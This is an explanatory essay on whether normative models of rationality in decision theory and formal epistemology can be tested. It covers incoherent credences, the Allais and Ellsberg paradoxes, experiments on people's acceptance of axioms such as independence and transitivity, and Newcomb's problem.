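In *Normative Modeling*, Titelbaum (2021) also asks whether modelling can work for norms as it does in science. As Roussos reports his view, a model is normative if it is meant to fit normative facts, such as the fact that it is irrational to believe a contradiction. Roussos thinks that the user's purpose determines whether a model is normative. A description of how the Buddha lived becomes a normative model once somebody uses it as a standard, though it still fits the same biographical facts. Likewise, an economist who uses Savage's axioms to predict choices has a descriptive model, whatever Savage intended. This disagreement makes little difference to testing, because on either view the modeller compares the model with considered judgements, since nobody can observe normative facts directly.

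Paul Weirich's *Change in the Decision Sciences* (2018) offers a way to take the claims literally by treating the principles of rational choice as conditional: if an agent has certain powers and faces a certain kind of problem, a rational choice maximises utility. We need empirical evidence to find out whether people have those powers, but not to establish that the principle holds for agents who do. Roussos doubts that such restrictions help, since a theory restricted far enough to be true would be about agents who are nothing like us.

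Weirich proposes removing the idealisations gradually. He compares them to the controls in an experiment. Boyle's law relates the pressure and volume of a gas at constant temperature, and the combined gas law allows the temperature to vary. Similarly, he starts with an agent who knows what every option would lead to and should pick the best. If she has only probabilities, she should maximise expected utility. If she also can't think about whole possible worlds, she can evaluate just the consequences that differ between her options. This gives the same ranking, because the parts she leaves out add the same amount to every option. For example, someone choosing an insurance deductible can ignore the parts of her life that the choice doesn't affect.

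Weirich holds that a real person who fails to maximise utility is irrational unless she has a good excuse, which people often have. For example, the stakes may be too small to justify the effort of finding the best option. Roussos is less hopeful than Weirich about removing idealisations, which scientists often find difficult or impossible. Weirich's examples show that idealisations about information and attention can be removed, but they do not help with independence, which he would have to defend as a principle.

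Some philosophers of science are stricter and say that nobody should draw normative conclusions from a model until it represents its subject accurately and predicts how it behaves. They have in mind simulations of research communities. Kevin Zollman, for example, found that simulated scientists who share results with fewer colleagues are more likely to settle on the better of two theories, because a misleading early result doesn't persuade everyone at once. Later simulations found the effect only under fairly narrow conditions. The demand is reasonable here, since advice to communicate less rests on a prediction about how doing so would affect real scientists.

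Transitivity isn't a prediction of that kind, so a survey showing that people violate it doesn't show that it's a bad norm. But the demand does apply to other parts of decision theory. The claim that people with circular preferences will lose money is a prediction. Descriptive accuracy also matters when health economists work out a patient's utilities and tell her how she should have ranked her treatments. If they have misjudged how much she fears dying during an operation, their advice will be based on preferences she doesn't have.

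### Getting closer to coherence

Credences are coherent if they satisfy the probability axioms. Most people have incoherent credences, and no one can check all their credences against each other. If coherence were worth having only when perfect, most people would have no reason to try for it.

The philosopher Julia Staffel argues that getting closer to coherence is worthwhile. The woman with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain was certain to lose 0.20 on her two bets. If she lowers both credences to 0.55, she pays 1.10 for bets that return 1.00 and loses 0.10. Her sure loss halves, although she is still incoherent.

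Doubling the bets would double the loss without making her any less coherent, so theorists often divide the loss by the total stakes. A loss of 0.10 on two bets of 1.00 each then becomes 0.05. Another approach is to measure how far her credences are from the nearest coherent ones. Staffel (2015) compared several proposals in *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions* and favoured one measure based on Dutch books, together with a corresponding distance measure.

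Her beliefs also become more accurate. The Brier score, a common measure of inaccuracy, is the sum of the squared gaps between each credence and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false). At 0.6 and 0.6 her score is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, whether it rains or not. It falls to 0.505 at 0.55 and 0.55, and to 0.50 at 0.5 and 0.5. Glauber De Bona and Staffel proved that, with suitable measures, moving straight towards the nearest coherent credences reduces both incoherence and inaccuracy, however things turn out.

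The direction in which she changes her credences matters. If she keeps her credence in rain at 0.6 and lowers her credence in no rain to 0.4, she becomes coherent. But her score is then 0.32 if it rains and 0.72 if it doesn't, so she may end up less accurate than when she started.

Boris Babic objects that judging incoherent people by their distance from coherence makes the comparison depend too much on luck, because learning can move them closer to coherence or further from it. Suppose the same woman thinks that a barometer is as likely to fall as not, and that it falls 80% of the time before rain and 40% of the time otherwise. To update, she multiplies her credences in rain and no rain by the probability of what she sees in each case, then divides by 0.5. If the barometer falls, her credences become 0.96 and 0.48, which add up to 1.44. If it doesn't, they become 0.24 and 0.72, which add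 up to 0.96. She follows the same rule either way, but she ends up less coherent if the barometer falls and more coherent if it doesn't.

### When closer is worse

In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published the theory of the second best. If one condition for an ideal outcome can't be met, meeting more of the others may make things worse. Suppose a factory pollutes a river and has no competitors. A monopolist usually produces too little, but this one's low output also limits the pollution. If the government can't control the pollution, breaking up the monopoly may do more harm than good.

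The same thing can happen with the axioms of expected utility. A man who prefers A to B and B to C, but has no view about A and C, violates completeness. If he then decides that he prefers C to A, his preferences become complete, but someone can now use them as a money pump.

Conditionalisation, the rule that ideal agents use to revise their credences when they get new evidence, raises a similar problem. Carr, in *Why Ideal Epistemology?*, suggests that people who start with unreasonable credences should break this rule. Suppose a doctor is 99.9% sure, for no good reason, that a patient has a rare disease. A test that is right 90% of the time comes back negative. If he follows the rule, he will still be about 99.1% sure. He would do better to adopt the credence he would now have if he had started with a sensible one.

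Konek's *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value* illustrates how this affects the advice to move towards coherence. Joshua knows that a coin has a 20% chance of landing heads, but his credences are 0.2 in heads and 0.2 in tails. The nearest coherent credences are 0.5 and 0.5. Adopting them would remove a sure loss of $0.60 on a pair of one-dollar bets and improve his accuracy whichever way the coin lands.

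Suppose Joshua must choose between option F, which pays 3 on heads and 4 on tails, and option G, which costs him 1 on heads and pays 6 on tails. Given the real chances, F is worth 3.8 on average (0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 4) and G is worth 4.6 (0.2 × −1 + 0.8 × 6). G is the better choice for anyone whose credence in heads is below one third. If Joshua decides by his credence in heads, he picks G now but would pick F after raising it to 0.5, so becoming more coherent would lead him to make the worse choice.

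Joshua should instead keep his credence of 0.2 in heads and raise his credence in tails towards 0.8. Staffel wouldn't disagree. She recommends moving towards the nearest coherent credences only when someone has no better information, and says that her theory evaluates credences without telling people how to change them. Konek objects that avoiding Dutch books is a poor measure of how well credences guide action, since a conspiracy theorist and an excellent forecaster may both be perfectly coherent. Konek proposes measuring how well someone's credences would guide them across many choices, and shows that if this measure is similar enough to the measure of accuracy, some route to coherence improves credences on both.

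### Should norms be within our reach?

Many philosophers think that people can't be obliged to do what they are unable to do. *Formal epistemology without demandingness* (2025) applies this to normative models, arguing that because such models are meant to guide people, the norms we draw from them shouldn't be excessively demanding.

Carr defends the demanding norms by arguing that "ought" always means "do the best thing possible, given the circumstances", and that different speakers hold different circumstances fixed. At 5.40 we can truly say that Kerry ought to return her library books by 6.00, and also that, since she is an hour away, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. In the same way, the ideal norm that people ought never to forget their evidence is true if we ignore human limits. A more forgiving norm, which takes those limits into account, is also true: people who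 forget some of their evidence ought to have credences that fit what they remember.

Carr also argues that only the ideal norms are free of convention. When we judge a student's reasoning, we could hold fixed her tiredness, her lack of a pencil or only the size of the human brain, and nothing about rationality seems to settle which. Ordinary standards can even be stricter than ideal ones. Carr imagines someone who infers directly from the basic axioms of arithmetic that every whole number is the sum of four squares. The theorem follows from the axioms, so this inference can never lead from truth to falsehood, but most people would call it a lucky guess. On Carr's account, people need to share a small set of rules that they can check, so that they can trust what others tell them, and several different sets would work equally well.

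David Thorstad starts with the limits of real agents. According to a symposium introduction in Syndicate, his book *Inquiry Under Bounds* argues that judgements of rationality should take account of people's limited abilities and the time and effort that thinking takes, and should assess how people inquire rather than the beliefs they end up with. He thinks that quick rules of thumb are often rational, depending on where people use them. For example, one well-known rule is to guess that if you have heard of only one of two cities, that city is larger. The rule works well where large cities are the famous ones, and badly where a small city is famous for something other than its size.

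The two views are more compatible than they seem. Carr can accept that a student with credence 0.5 in an unproved logical truth is doing as well as she can, and Thorstad can accept that a being with unlimited time would do better. They disagree about which judgement is more fundamental. Carr is probably right that there is no single correct list of human limits. But how often a rule of thumb gives the right answer is a matter of fact once the limits and surroundings are specified, so not everything in a theory of bounded rationality is a matter of convention.

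Thorstad's approach is better for giving advice. Amartya Sen made a similar point about theories of perfect justice, saying that a hiker can compare two mountains without knowing which mountain is the tallest in the world. Carr replies that we can learn what rationality fundamentally is only by studying the ideal. But Carr accepts that the ideal rules don't determine how to rank states that fall short of the ideal, and that being nearer to it isn't always better. Joshua's case supports this, because the probability axioms permit either 0.5 and 0.5 or 0.2 and 0.8, and the coin's known bias made one of them the better choice.

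## Can experiments on people count against a norm of rationality?

Beck and Jahn leave open whether independence is a norm of rationality. Economists and psychologists have argued about this since 1952, when Allais devised two choices between gambles.

- *First choice.* A pays 100 million for certain. B gives a 10% chance of 500 million, an 89% chance of 100 million and a 1% chance of nothing.
- *Second choice.* C gives an 11% chance of 100 million, and otherwise nothing. D gives a 10% chance of 500 million, and otherwise nothing.

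Many people choose A over B and D over C. We can set the utility of winning nothing at 0. If someone who maximises expected utility prefers A to B, then u(100) > 0.10 × u(500) + 0.89 × u(100). Subtracting 0.89 × u(100) from both sides leaves 0.11 × u(100) > 0.10 × u(500). But if she prefers D to C, then 0.10 × u(500) > 0.11 × u(100), which is the reverse, so no utilities can fit both choices.

Let L be a lottery that pays 500 million with probability 10/11 and otherwise nothing. A is the same as an 11% chance of 100 million together with an 89% chance of 100 million. B is an 11% chance of L together with an 89% chance of 100 million. C and D are the same as A and B, except that the 89% chance pays nothing. By independence, an agent should prefer A to B exactly when she prefers 100 million to L, and likewise for C and D. So anyone who picks A should also pick C.

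This derivation treats a lottery over lotteries as equivalent to a single lottery with the same final probabilities. Mongin points out in *The Allais paradox* that people's choices alone therefore can't show whether they reject independence or this equivalence. Most theorists blame independence, partly because new theories are easier to build without it.

Someone can choose A and D by following one rule throughout, so the choices need not be a mistake. The pessimist, for example, values every lottery by the worse of two draws. If 100 million has utility 1 for her and 500 million has utility 2, then A is worth 1 and B about 0.99, because two draws from B will include a blank about 2% of the time. C is worth about 0.012 (0.11² × 1) and D is worth 0.02 (0.10² × 2), so she picks A over B and D over C.

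### Savage corrects himself

Allais put a problem of this kind to Savage at a conference in Paris in May 1952, and Savage gave answers that violated his own theory. In *Foundations of Statistics* he admitted that A and D had appealed to him at first. He then imagined drawing one of a hundred numbered tickets, with prizes in dollars.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
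| A | 500,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| B | 0 | 2,500,000 | 500,000 |
| C | 500,000 | 500,000 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 2,500,000 | 0 |

If Savage draws one of tickets 12 to 100, his prize is the same whether he chose A or B, and the same whether he chose C or D. He therefore ignored those tickets. On the remaining tickets, the choice between A and B is the same as the choice between C and D. This reasoning uses his *sure-thing principle*, the counterpart to independence for acts, under which a preference between two acts shouldn't depend on the cases where they have the same outcome. He still preferred A, so he switched from D to C and wrote that he had "corrected an error".

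Savage took the revised choice as the test because his theory was meant to help people notice their own inconsistencies. A first reaction shows only what someone prefers before noticing an inconsistency. Savage compared himself to a man who is about to order a radio with a new car, then realises that he would never pay that much for a radio if he already owned the car.

The test could also count against the theory. Savage said that anyone who kept such a pair of preferences after thorough deliberation would have to abandon or modify the principle (quoted in Guala 1999, *Economics and the Laboratory*).

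Ole Hagen objected in 1972 that the probabilities don't determine Savage's arrangement of the tickets. The winning tickets for D could be 91 to 100 instead of 2 to 11, and then ignoring the shared outcomes no longer makes the two choices identical. Mongin calls Savage's reasoning specious for this reason, but that seems too harsh. Allais's gambles specify only probabilities, so someone who takes them at face value shouldn't care which ten tickets win. If she accepts Savage's reasoning for his arrangement, she is committed to the same preference under Hagen's. But she can still deny, as Allais did, that tickets 12 to 100 are irrelevant.

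### Allais and the prudent man

Allais disputed the claim that a rational man would obey expected utility theory. Almost nobody at the Paris conference thought that the theory described how people really choose. He thought rationality under risk requires a consistent ranking of options, the use of objective probabilities where they exist, and never preferring a plainly worse lottery. These requirements don't imply the independence axiom. He proposed to find out whether rationality demands anything more by looking at how people "commonly considered rational" behave.

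He thought very prudent people would choose A and D, and gave two reasons. First, they value a large prize that is certain, but may choose the larger prize once every option is risky. Second, the value of each chance in a lottery depends on the others. An 11% chance of 100 million has a different value when the other 89% also brings 100 million than when it brings nothing.

An example by the engineer Morlat, from the same conference, supports the second reason without involving certainty. Suppose you can swap a 50% chance of 2,000 francs for a 50% chance of a million, but doing so raises your risk of being guillotined by one percentage point. Morlat reported that many reasonable people refuse the swap if it raises the risk from 1% to 2% but accept it if the risk goes from 49% to 50%. Independence requires them to treat the two offers alike.

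The difficulty with Allais's proposal is deciding who counts as rational. He sent a questionnaire to correspondents he had selected and gave a shorter one to members of his seminar, and 46% of them violated expected utility theory in the choices between A, B, C and D. A critic could say that he had picked people who thought as he did. Allais answered that there must be independent grounds for calling someone rational, such as consistent choices where no risk is involved. This avoids circularity, but someone who meets that standard can still reason badly about probabilities.

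Mongin distinguishes two conclusions that Allais might have drawn. The weaker is that a rational person may violate the independence axiom, and the stronger is that in some situations a rational person must violate it. Allais was tempted by the stronger conclusion, but his examples support only the weaker one, because prudence in his sense is a matter of temperament and a rational person may lack it. The weaker conclusion still refutes the claim that rationality requires everyone to obey the axiom.

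### What makes a choice a counterexample?

A defender of the axiom can dismiss any choice that violates it as irrational. Guala compares this to a move Lakatos described in mathematics, where someone faced with the hollow cube declares that it isn't really a polyhedron. If "rational" just means obeying the axioms, no choice could count against them, and we could no longer distinguish breaking an axiom from making a mistake.

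Guala finds a better method in the exchange between Savage and Allais and calls it *normative falsification*. A choice counts against a norm if people stand by the choice after reflection and it is based on an intelligible principle. Allais had complained that Savage described the gambles without mentioning the theory that led Allais to them. On Guala's account the complaint was fair, because people's reflection counts only after they have heard the case for both sides.

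In 1961, the economist and analyst Daniel Ellsberg used Savage's procedure to test the sure-thing principle. *Daniel Ellsberg and the Validation of Normative Propositions* (Zappia 2016) describes his urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". If their credences obeyed the probability axioms, the first preference would mean that they consider red more likely than black. The second would mean the reverse, since both of its bets include yellow.

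Ellsberg put his examples to decision theorists and other sophisticated people, gave them time to reconsider, and found many whom he called "unrepentant violators", including Savage. Howard Raiffa replied that such people needed to be taught the theory, but Savage wrote the theory, so this reply is hard to apply to him.

Ellsberg also saw that he needed a rival principle. His own rule averages a bet's expected payoff on the best estimate of the probabilities with its expected payoff on the worst estimate that the evidence allows. Suppose a winning bet pays $90 and the two expected payoffs have equal weight. A bet on red is worth $30 on any estimate. A bet on black is worth $30 if half of the 60 balls are black but nothing if none are, so the average is $15. "Black or yellow" is worth $60 on any estimate, while "red or yellow" averages $45. The rule therefore gives the usual preferences.

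These polls were informal, and the respondents knew who was asking. But Savage had said that a person who refused to follow the principle after careful thought would have to give it up. By that standard, a few careful violators matter more than a large survey of first reactions.

### Asking people to think again

Kenneth MacCrimmon published the first proper experiment of this kind in 1968. Mongin reports that the subjects were 38 business people, who chose between investments based on Allais's gambles. About 40% made the choices that Allais expected. They then read two prepared answers, one defending the sure-thing principle and one appealing to the value of certainty, and wrote down which they accepted. In later interviews, people moved towards accepting the sure-thing principle, but they may have taken the interviewer's explanations as a hint about the right answer.

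Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky therefore replaced the interview in 1974 with a second round of choices. Their subjects first chose between Allais's original gambles and then read an argument against their choices. In the final round, 17 of the 29 still chose as Allais expected. Slovic and Tversky then had 39 new subjects rate the arguments before making any choices. They tended to rate Allais's argument higher, but most of their choices agreed with Savage. Slovic and Tversky couldn't reconcile the two results.

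MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson got a similarly puzzling result in 1979, when they asked 19 people to choose between many gambles and rate general rules from 0 to 10. For gambles with the structure of A, B, C and D, ten people's choices always agreed with expected utility theory. On average, those ten rated the theory's rules lower than a rule in favour of certainty.

Mongin thinks later researchers were wrong to abandon this line of work, and proposes an improved version. People would choose between gambles, rate general rules and then choose between different gambles. Researchers would count subjects as rational if their final choices agreed with the rules they had endorsed, and then see how many of these subjects favoured independence and how many favoured a rule like Allais's. Researchers would thus identify the rational subjects by experiment instead of relying on Allais to pick them. But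 they would also have to count people as rational who believe the gambler's fallacy and bet accordingly.

### Choosing axioms for money

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, gave people a financial reason to say which axioms they accept. Their 110 subjects, mostly students at Ohio State University, first saw abstract rules in which coloured circles stood for unknown lotteries. Under the transitivity rule, for example, if you chose blue over orange and orange over green, the rule would choose blue over green for you. For each rule, subjects decided whether to let it choose for them or to choose themselves, and either decision could determine their pay.

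Besides transitivity, independence and dominance (never choosing a plainly worse lottery), they tested three other axioms:

- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* Someone who picks A out of A, B and C also picks A out of just A and B.
- *Branch independence.* If two lotteries share a part, replacing it with the same thing in both doesn't change the preference between them. This is the piece of independence that Allais's choices violate.
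- *Consistency.* Someone gives the same answer when the same choice comes up again.

People might accept any rule that an experimenter shows them, or use rules to save effort. To check, the researchers added a nonsensical reversed version of each axiom. Under reversed transitivity, someone who chose blue over orange and orange over green would get green rather than blue. Subjects chose the real axioms about 85% of the time and the reversed ones about 10% of the time, so they weren't agreeing to everything.

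The subjects next made 33 choices between lotteries, many of them modelled on known violations. Those who had chosen an axiom violated it no less often than those who hadn't. The researchers then showed the subjects each conflict between a rule they had chosen and their lottery choices. The subjects could drop the rule, change the choices, do both or do neither. In 47% of 468 conflicts with an axiom, they changed their choices to fit it. In 13% they dropped the axiom without changing their choices, and in 37% they left the conflict unresolved. When the conflict was with a reversed axiom, they changed their choices to fit it in only 20% of cases and dropped it in 35%.

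Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that violations are often mistakes by the violators' own standards. But the averages combine very different results for different axioms. For irrelevant alternatives, people changed their choices in 78% of conflicts with the axiom and in 14% of conflicts with its reverse. For independence, the figures were 34% and 24%. In a second study, which examined independence more closely with 500 people online, the figure was 31% for both. So people prefer independence to its reverse when they see the two as abstract rules, but when their choices conflict with a rule, they are no more likely to change them to fit independence than to fit its reverse.

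Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed these data to look for differences between axioms and ran a new experiment with 451 people on irrelevant alternatives alone. They confirm that people want to follow the axioms, but find evidence that people see violations as mistakes for only two of the six, irrelevant alternatives and transitivity. They suggest that people may fail to recognise violations of the more demanding axioms even when someone points them out.

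### Mistakes or intentions?

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Nielsen and Rehbeck. They find that roughly 70% of violations are intentional and 30% are mistakes. They argue that the earlier design favoured the axioms in several ways. Real axioms look better beside nonsensical ones, the abstract pictures did not show why someone might want to break a rule, and only people who had chosen an axiom could reconsider their violations of it.

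Their own experiment, run in Bonn, left out the reversed rules and called each axiom a "choice assistant". It displayed the lotteries so that subjects could see what they might regret, such as one lottery paying €30 on exactly the numbers where the other paid nothing. All subjects could revise everything, whether or not they had chosen the axiom. Dominance was chosen by 83% and transitivity by 68%, but branch independence by only 40%.

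The 70% figure is the share of intentional violations among only those cases that could be classified as mistaken or intentional. With 237 subjects and four axioms, there were 948 combinations of a person and an axiom. In 59% of these the person never violated the axiom, and in another 16% the behaviour was too mixed to classify. That leaves 240 clear cases. In 73 of them the person ended up wanting to follow the axiom and changed her choices to fit it, so the researchers count her earlier violation as a mistake. In the other 167 she ended up not wanting to follow the axiom and was still violating it, which they count as intentional. These intentional violations make up about 18% of all the combinations.

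Even "intentional" may be too strong. Most people in this group had declined the axiom at the start and didn't change their minds, but declining meant only that they would rather choose for themselves. Nielsen and Rehbeck note about their own version that someone who agrees with a rule and expects to follow it anyway has little reason to hand over the choice. When Herweg and colleagues counted only people who had chosen the axiom at the start, the intentional share fell by about 30 percentage points for each axiom. The newer design probably counts some people who merely like to make their own decisions, although it also includes people who reject an axiom from the outset, whom the earlier design left out.

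| Axiom | Conflicts in which people changed their choices to fit it (Nielsen and Rehbeck) | Do people see violations as mistakes? (Bayle and colleagues) | Clear violations counted as intentional (Herweg and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | 78% | Yes | Not tested |
| Transitivity | 66% | Yes | 73% |
| Consistency | 79% | No evidence | 75% |
| Branch independence | 55% | No evidence | 91% |
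| Independence | 34% | No evidence | Not tested |
| Dominance | 29% | No evidence | 45% |

The two figures for consistency aren't comparable, because Herweg and colleagues use "consistency" to mean a different axiom, which requires people to treat lotteries with the same probabilities alike.

The sharpest disagreement seems to be over transitivity, but much of it may come from which lotteries the experiments used. According to Nielsen and Rehbeck's appendix, 32 of their 41 violations came from a list of choices between a gamble and various sums of money. Someone might take $14.50 over the gamble and then take the gamble over $15, which is almost certainly a slip. People corrected 22 of these violations. The other nine involved sets of three lotteries in which regret can lead to circular preferences, as in the Bonn experiment. People corrected only five of those.

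The results for dominance show why we can't read a refusal to revise as a rejection of the axiom. Ninety per cent of Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects chose dominance as a rule, more than chose any other axiom, yet they left 49% of their conflicts with it unresolved. In one question the better lottery gave a 90% chance of $9.75, a 5% chance of $1.50 and a 5% chance of $1.25. The worse one gave an 85% chance of $9.75, a 5% chance of $9 and a 10% chance of $1.25. The worse lottery is tempting because its second prize is $9 instead of $1.50, and it takes some work to see that this doesn't make up for its lower chance of $9.75 and higher chance of $1.25.

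Similarly, Herweg and colleagues found that about half of their main group violated dominance at least once, but none of 112 other people did when shown the same lotteries with the prizes listed in order. People who don't revise choices that conflict with independence may also have failed to see the conflict, so this evidence against independence is weaker than it first appears.

Branch independence is the best candidate for an axiom that people reject on purpose. Fewer than half of the Bonn subjects wanted to follow it, and the share of violations that were intentional stayed high (86%) with the plainer display. In the Ohio experiment, however, people resolved 12 of the 22 conflicts by changing their choices to fit the axiom, and none by only dropping it. Both experiments used small stakes, so neither shows what people would do if they could win a fortune, as in Allais's problem.

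### From "is" to "ought"

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981) that experiments could never show people to be fundamentally irrational. On his view, norms of reasoning come from bringing ordinary people's intuitions into reflective equilibrium. Those intuitions come from the same underlying ability that people use when they reason, so the norms can't imply that this ability is faulty. He compared this to grammar, where individual speakers make slips but a whole community can't be wrong about its own language. He accepted that an experiment might reveal slips, ignorance of some mathematics, or an experimenter's use of the wrong norm.

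Cohen's argument depends on building norms from untrained intuitions alone, so it fails for Rawls's wider equilibrium, in which outside evidence can overturn those intuitions. The argument also does not settle Allais's case. Under it, we could call the choice of A and D a slip or say that independence is the wrong norm, and we would need some further reason to decide between the two.

The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West replied to arguments like Cohen's in 2000. If errors were only momentary slips, someone who made an error on one problem would be no more likely than anyone else to make one on the next. But they found that the same people tend to do badly on many different problems, and that students with higher scores on university entrance tests tend to do better. Building on a suggestion by Slovic and Tversky, they also proposed using such differences to judge the norms.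 If people who understand a problem better tend to give the standard answer, this supports the standard, and if they don't, the experimenter may be using the wrong standard.

Nielsen and Rehbeck's online study allows a rough test of independence by this criterion, but the result is unclear. Participants were also given puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. When their choices conflicted with independence, people who scored below average on the puzzles changed the choices in 36% of cases and dropped the axiom in 17%. People who scored above average changed their choices in 27% and dropped the axiom in 30%. So the more reflective people were less inclined to defer to independence. But people who had understood the instructions better were more likely to choose the axiom in the first place.

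Shira Elqayam and Jonathan Evans objected in 2011 that this approach infers "ought" from "is". Their targets included Stanovich and West, as well as Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater's work on a card puzzle. People see four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7, and choose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The logically correct answer is E and 7, but many people pick E and 4. Oaksford and Chater argued that E and 4 is a good choice for someone who wants to gain as much information as possible and thinks that vowels and even numbers are rare. Elqayam and Evans accept that data can favour one description of people's thinking over another, but deny that data can show which of two norms people ought to follow. They think psychologists would do better to stop judging their subjects.

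Vincenzo Crupi and Vittorio Girotto replied in 2014 that such reasoning need not be a fallacy. To call an answer wrong, an experimenter needs a norm and an assumption that the norm applies to the problem as her subjects understand it. If many careful people give another answer, she has a reason to doubt that assumption. For example, they may think the four cards are a sample from a larger pack. She hasn't derived a norm from facts alone, because one of her premises was already a norm. Crupi and Girotto add that worrying about the right norm has often led psychologists to discoveries.

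Their answer works best when the dispute is about how people understood the problem. Those who choose A over B may fear the misery of getting nothing after turning down a certain fortune. In that case, "nothing" isn't the same outcome in B as in D, and they haven't violated independence. A researcher can test this if she fixes beforehand which feelings count. But if some people say that they care only about the money, fully understand Savage's tickets, and still want A and D, the dispute with them is about the norm itself.

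### Gilboa's definition

Itzhak Gilboa's 2010 essay *Questions in Decision Theory* defines behaviour as irrational for a particular person if she would regret it, or feel embarrassed by it, once someone had explained the analysis to her. If she would happily repeat the choice, it is rational for her. By this definition, choosing A and D was irrational for Savage but rational for Allais, so whether an axiom binds someone is partly an empirical question. An axiom is worth teaching if explaining it makes people change their choices. If it doesn't, decision theorists should look for a better one.

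Gilboa's definition makes it easier to get from "is" to "ought" by weakening what "ought" means. Someone who thinks that everyone might be mistaken about independence, even after full reflection, will object that Gilboa is no longer describing rationality. But the standard is attractive for an adviser because it appeals only to what the client herself would accept.

It also needs a condition that the person has understood the analysis. Mongin notes that Gilboa admits people who never change their minds might count as rational. The subjects who kept choosing a plainly worse lottery, after asking for a rule that forbids it, would count as rational too. A researcher would have to test their understanding separately, for example by asking them to explain the conflict or find it in new lotteries. The researcher would also have to vary who presents the analysis and in what order, since Slovic and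 Tversky got different results by changing the order alone.

These experiments are relevant even to people who reject Gilboa's definition. In Paris, Savage called his axioms principles that "nobody would like deliberately to contravene". That is a claim about people, and Ellsberg's colleagues who stood by their violations are good evidence that it is false. A defender of independence can reply that those colleagues are all wrong, but can no longer support the axiom by saying that everyone accepts it.

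## Does earning more show that a decision theory is right?

Savage and Allais both appealed to what people accept after reflection, and careful people still disagree about independence. Comparing earnings seems more objective. If followers of one decision theory regularly end up richer than followers of another in the same situation, the poorer ones seem to have a reason to doubt their theory.

The case decision theorists argue about most is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. You face a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or take both. Yesterday, someone whose predictions are right 99% of the time predicted your choice. If she expected you to take only the opaque box, she put $1,000,000 in it. Otherwise she left it empty.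 Your choice cannot change what is in the boxes.

To calculate an expected utility, you need a probability that the million is there, and two theories disagree about which probability to use. (The calculations below treat dollars as units of utility.)

*Causal decision theory* evaluates an act by what it is likely to bring about. Your choice can't affect the contents of the box, so you use the same probability q that it contains $1,000,000 for both acts. Taking one box is worth $1,000,000q and taking both is worth $1,000,000q + $1,000, so taking both is better by $1,000 whatever q is.

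Under *evidential decision theory*, you evaluate an act by how good it would be to learn that you had done it, so you use the probability of the million given each act. Taking one box is worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000. Taking both is worth 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = $11,000, so on this theory you should take one box.

The predictor doesn't have to be nearly this accurate. If she is right with probability p, taking one box and taking both have the same evidential expected value when 1,000,000p = 1,000p + 1,001,000(1 − p), which gives p = 0.5005. Evidential decision theorists will take one box if p is even slightly higher.

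### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers tease two-boxers by asking why they aren't rich if they are so smart. *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"* (Ahmed and Price, 2011) defends a serious version of this argument. On this version, one-boxers win more on average, so causal decision theorists are committed to an option that everyone can see in advance will do worse. In a 2014 book, Arif Ahmed still considered this a strong argument.

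Allan Gibbard and William Harper replied in 1978 that if someone is good at predicting behaviour and rewards irrationality, irrational people will get rich. David Lewis agreed in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), writing that two-boxers never had the chance to choose a million because "the riches were reserved for the irrational".

Lewis then asked whether one-boxers have to accept that this can happen, and concluded that they don't. Suppose the predictor announces that she will leave the million exactly when she expects the choice that is irrational by evidential decision theory. If that choice is taking one box, one-boxers will get the million, so taking one box is excellent news and isn't irrational by that theory. The same reasoning applies to taking both. If neither choice is irrational, she never leaves the million, but then taking one box is worse by $1,000 and so is irrational. Nobody could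 therefore carry out this policy on people who know about it. An evidential decision theorist can go on treating foreseeable riches as a sign of rationality, and a causal decision theorist can go on denying that they are. Lewis called this a standoff and regretted it.

To illustrate the disagreement, suppose 1,000 people take one box, 1,000 take both, and the predictor correctly predicts 99% of the choices in each group.

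| | Million in the box | No million | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 990 people get $1,000,000 | 10 people get nothing | $990,000 |
| Take both | 10 people get $1,001,000 | 990 people get $1,000 | $11,000 |

One-boxers compare the average winnings of people who take one box with those of people who take both, while two-boxers compare people who faced the same boxes. Among those people, taking both always brings $1,000 more. Both sides can already predict every number in the table, so running a simulation wouldn't settle their disagreement about which numbers to compare.

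It seems that the people we compare should differ only in their decisions and in what those decisions make a difference to. For example, a hospital shouldn't get credit for a high survival rate if its patients were healthier when they arrived. Taking one box makes a difference to whether the million is there if giving evidence of something counts as making a difference to it. If only causing it counts, comparing the averages is unfair. Each side therefore needs something close to its own theory to show that its comparison is the fair one.

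In 2008, Frank Arntzenius tried to use the same argument against evidential decision theory. In his example, the Yankees win 90% of their games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each game, a perfect predictor tells you whether you will win your bet. If you will win, it is better to have bet on the Red Sox and win $2 instead of $1, and if you will lose, it is better to have bet on them and lose $1 instead of $2. An evidential decision theorist therefore always bets on the Red Sox and loses 70 cents a game on average (0.1 × 2 − 0.9 × 1). Anyone who always bets on the Yankees, as Arntzenius thought a causal decision theorist would, makes an average of 70 cents a game.

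Ahmed and Price deny that this is a counterexample. One possible reply is that among people who have heard the same announcement, those who bet on the Red Sox do better. Two-boxers similarly compare people who faced the same boxes, though an evidential decision theorist can point out that the bettors have heard the announcement, while nobody has looked into the opaque box. Wolfgang Schwarz thinks the example shows that arguments from riches prove too much unless everyone faces the same choice. If a host offers causal decision theorists a fine menu and evidential decision theorists only stale bread or rotten meat, the better meals are not evidence for causal decision theory.

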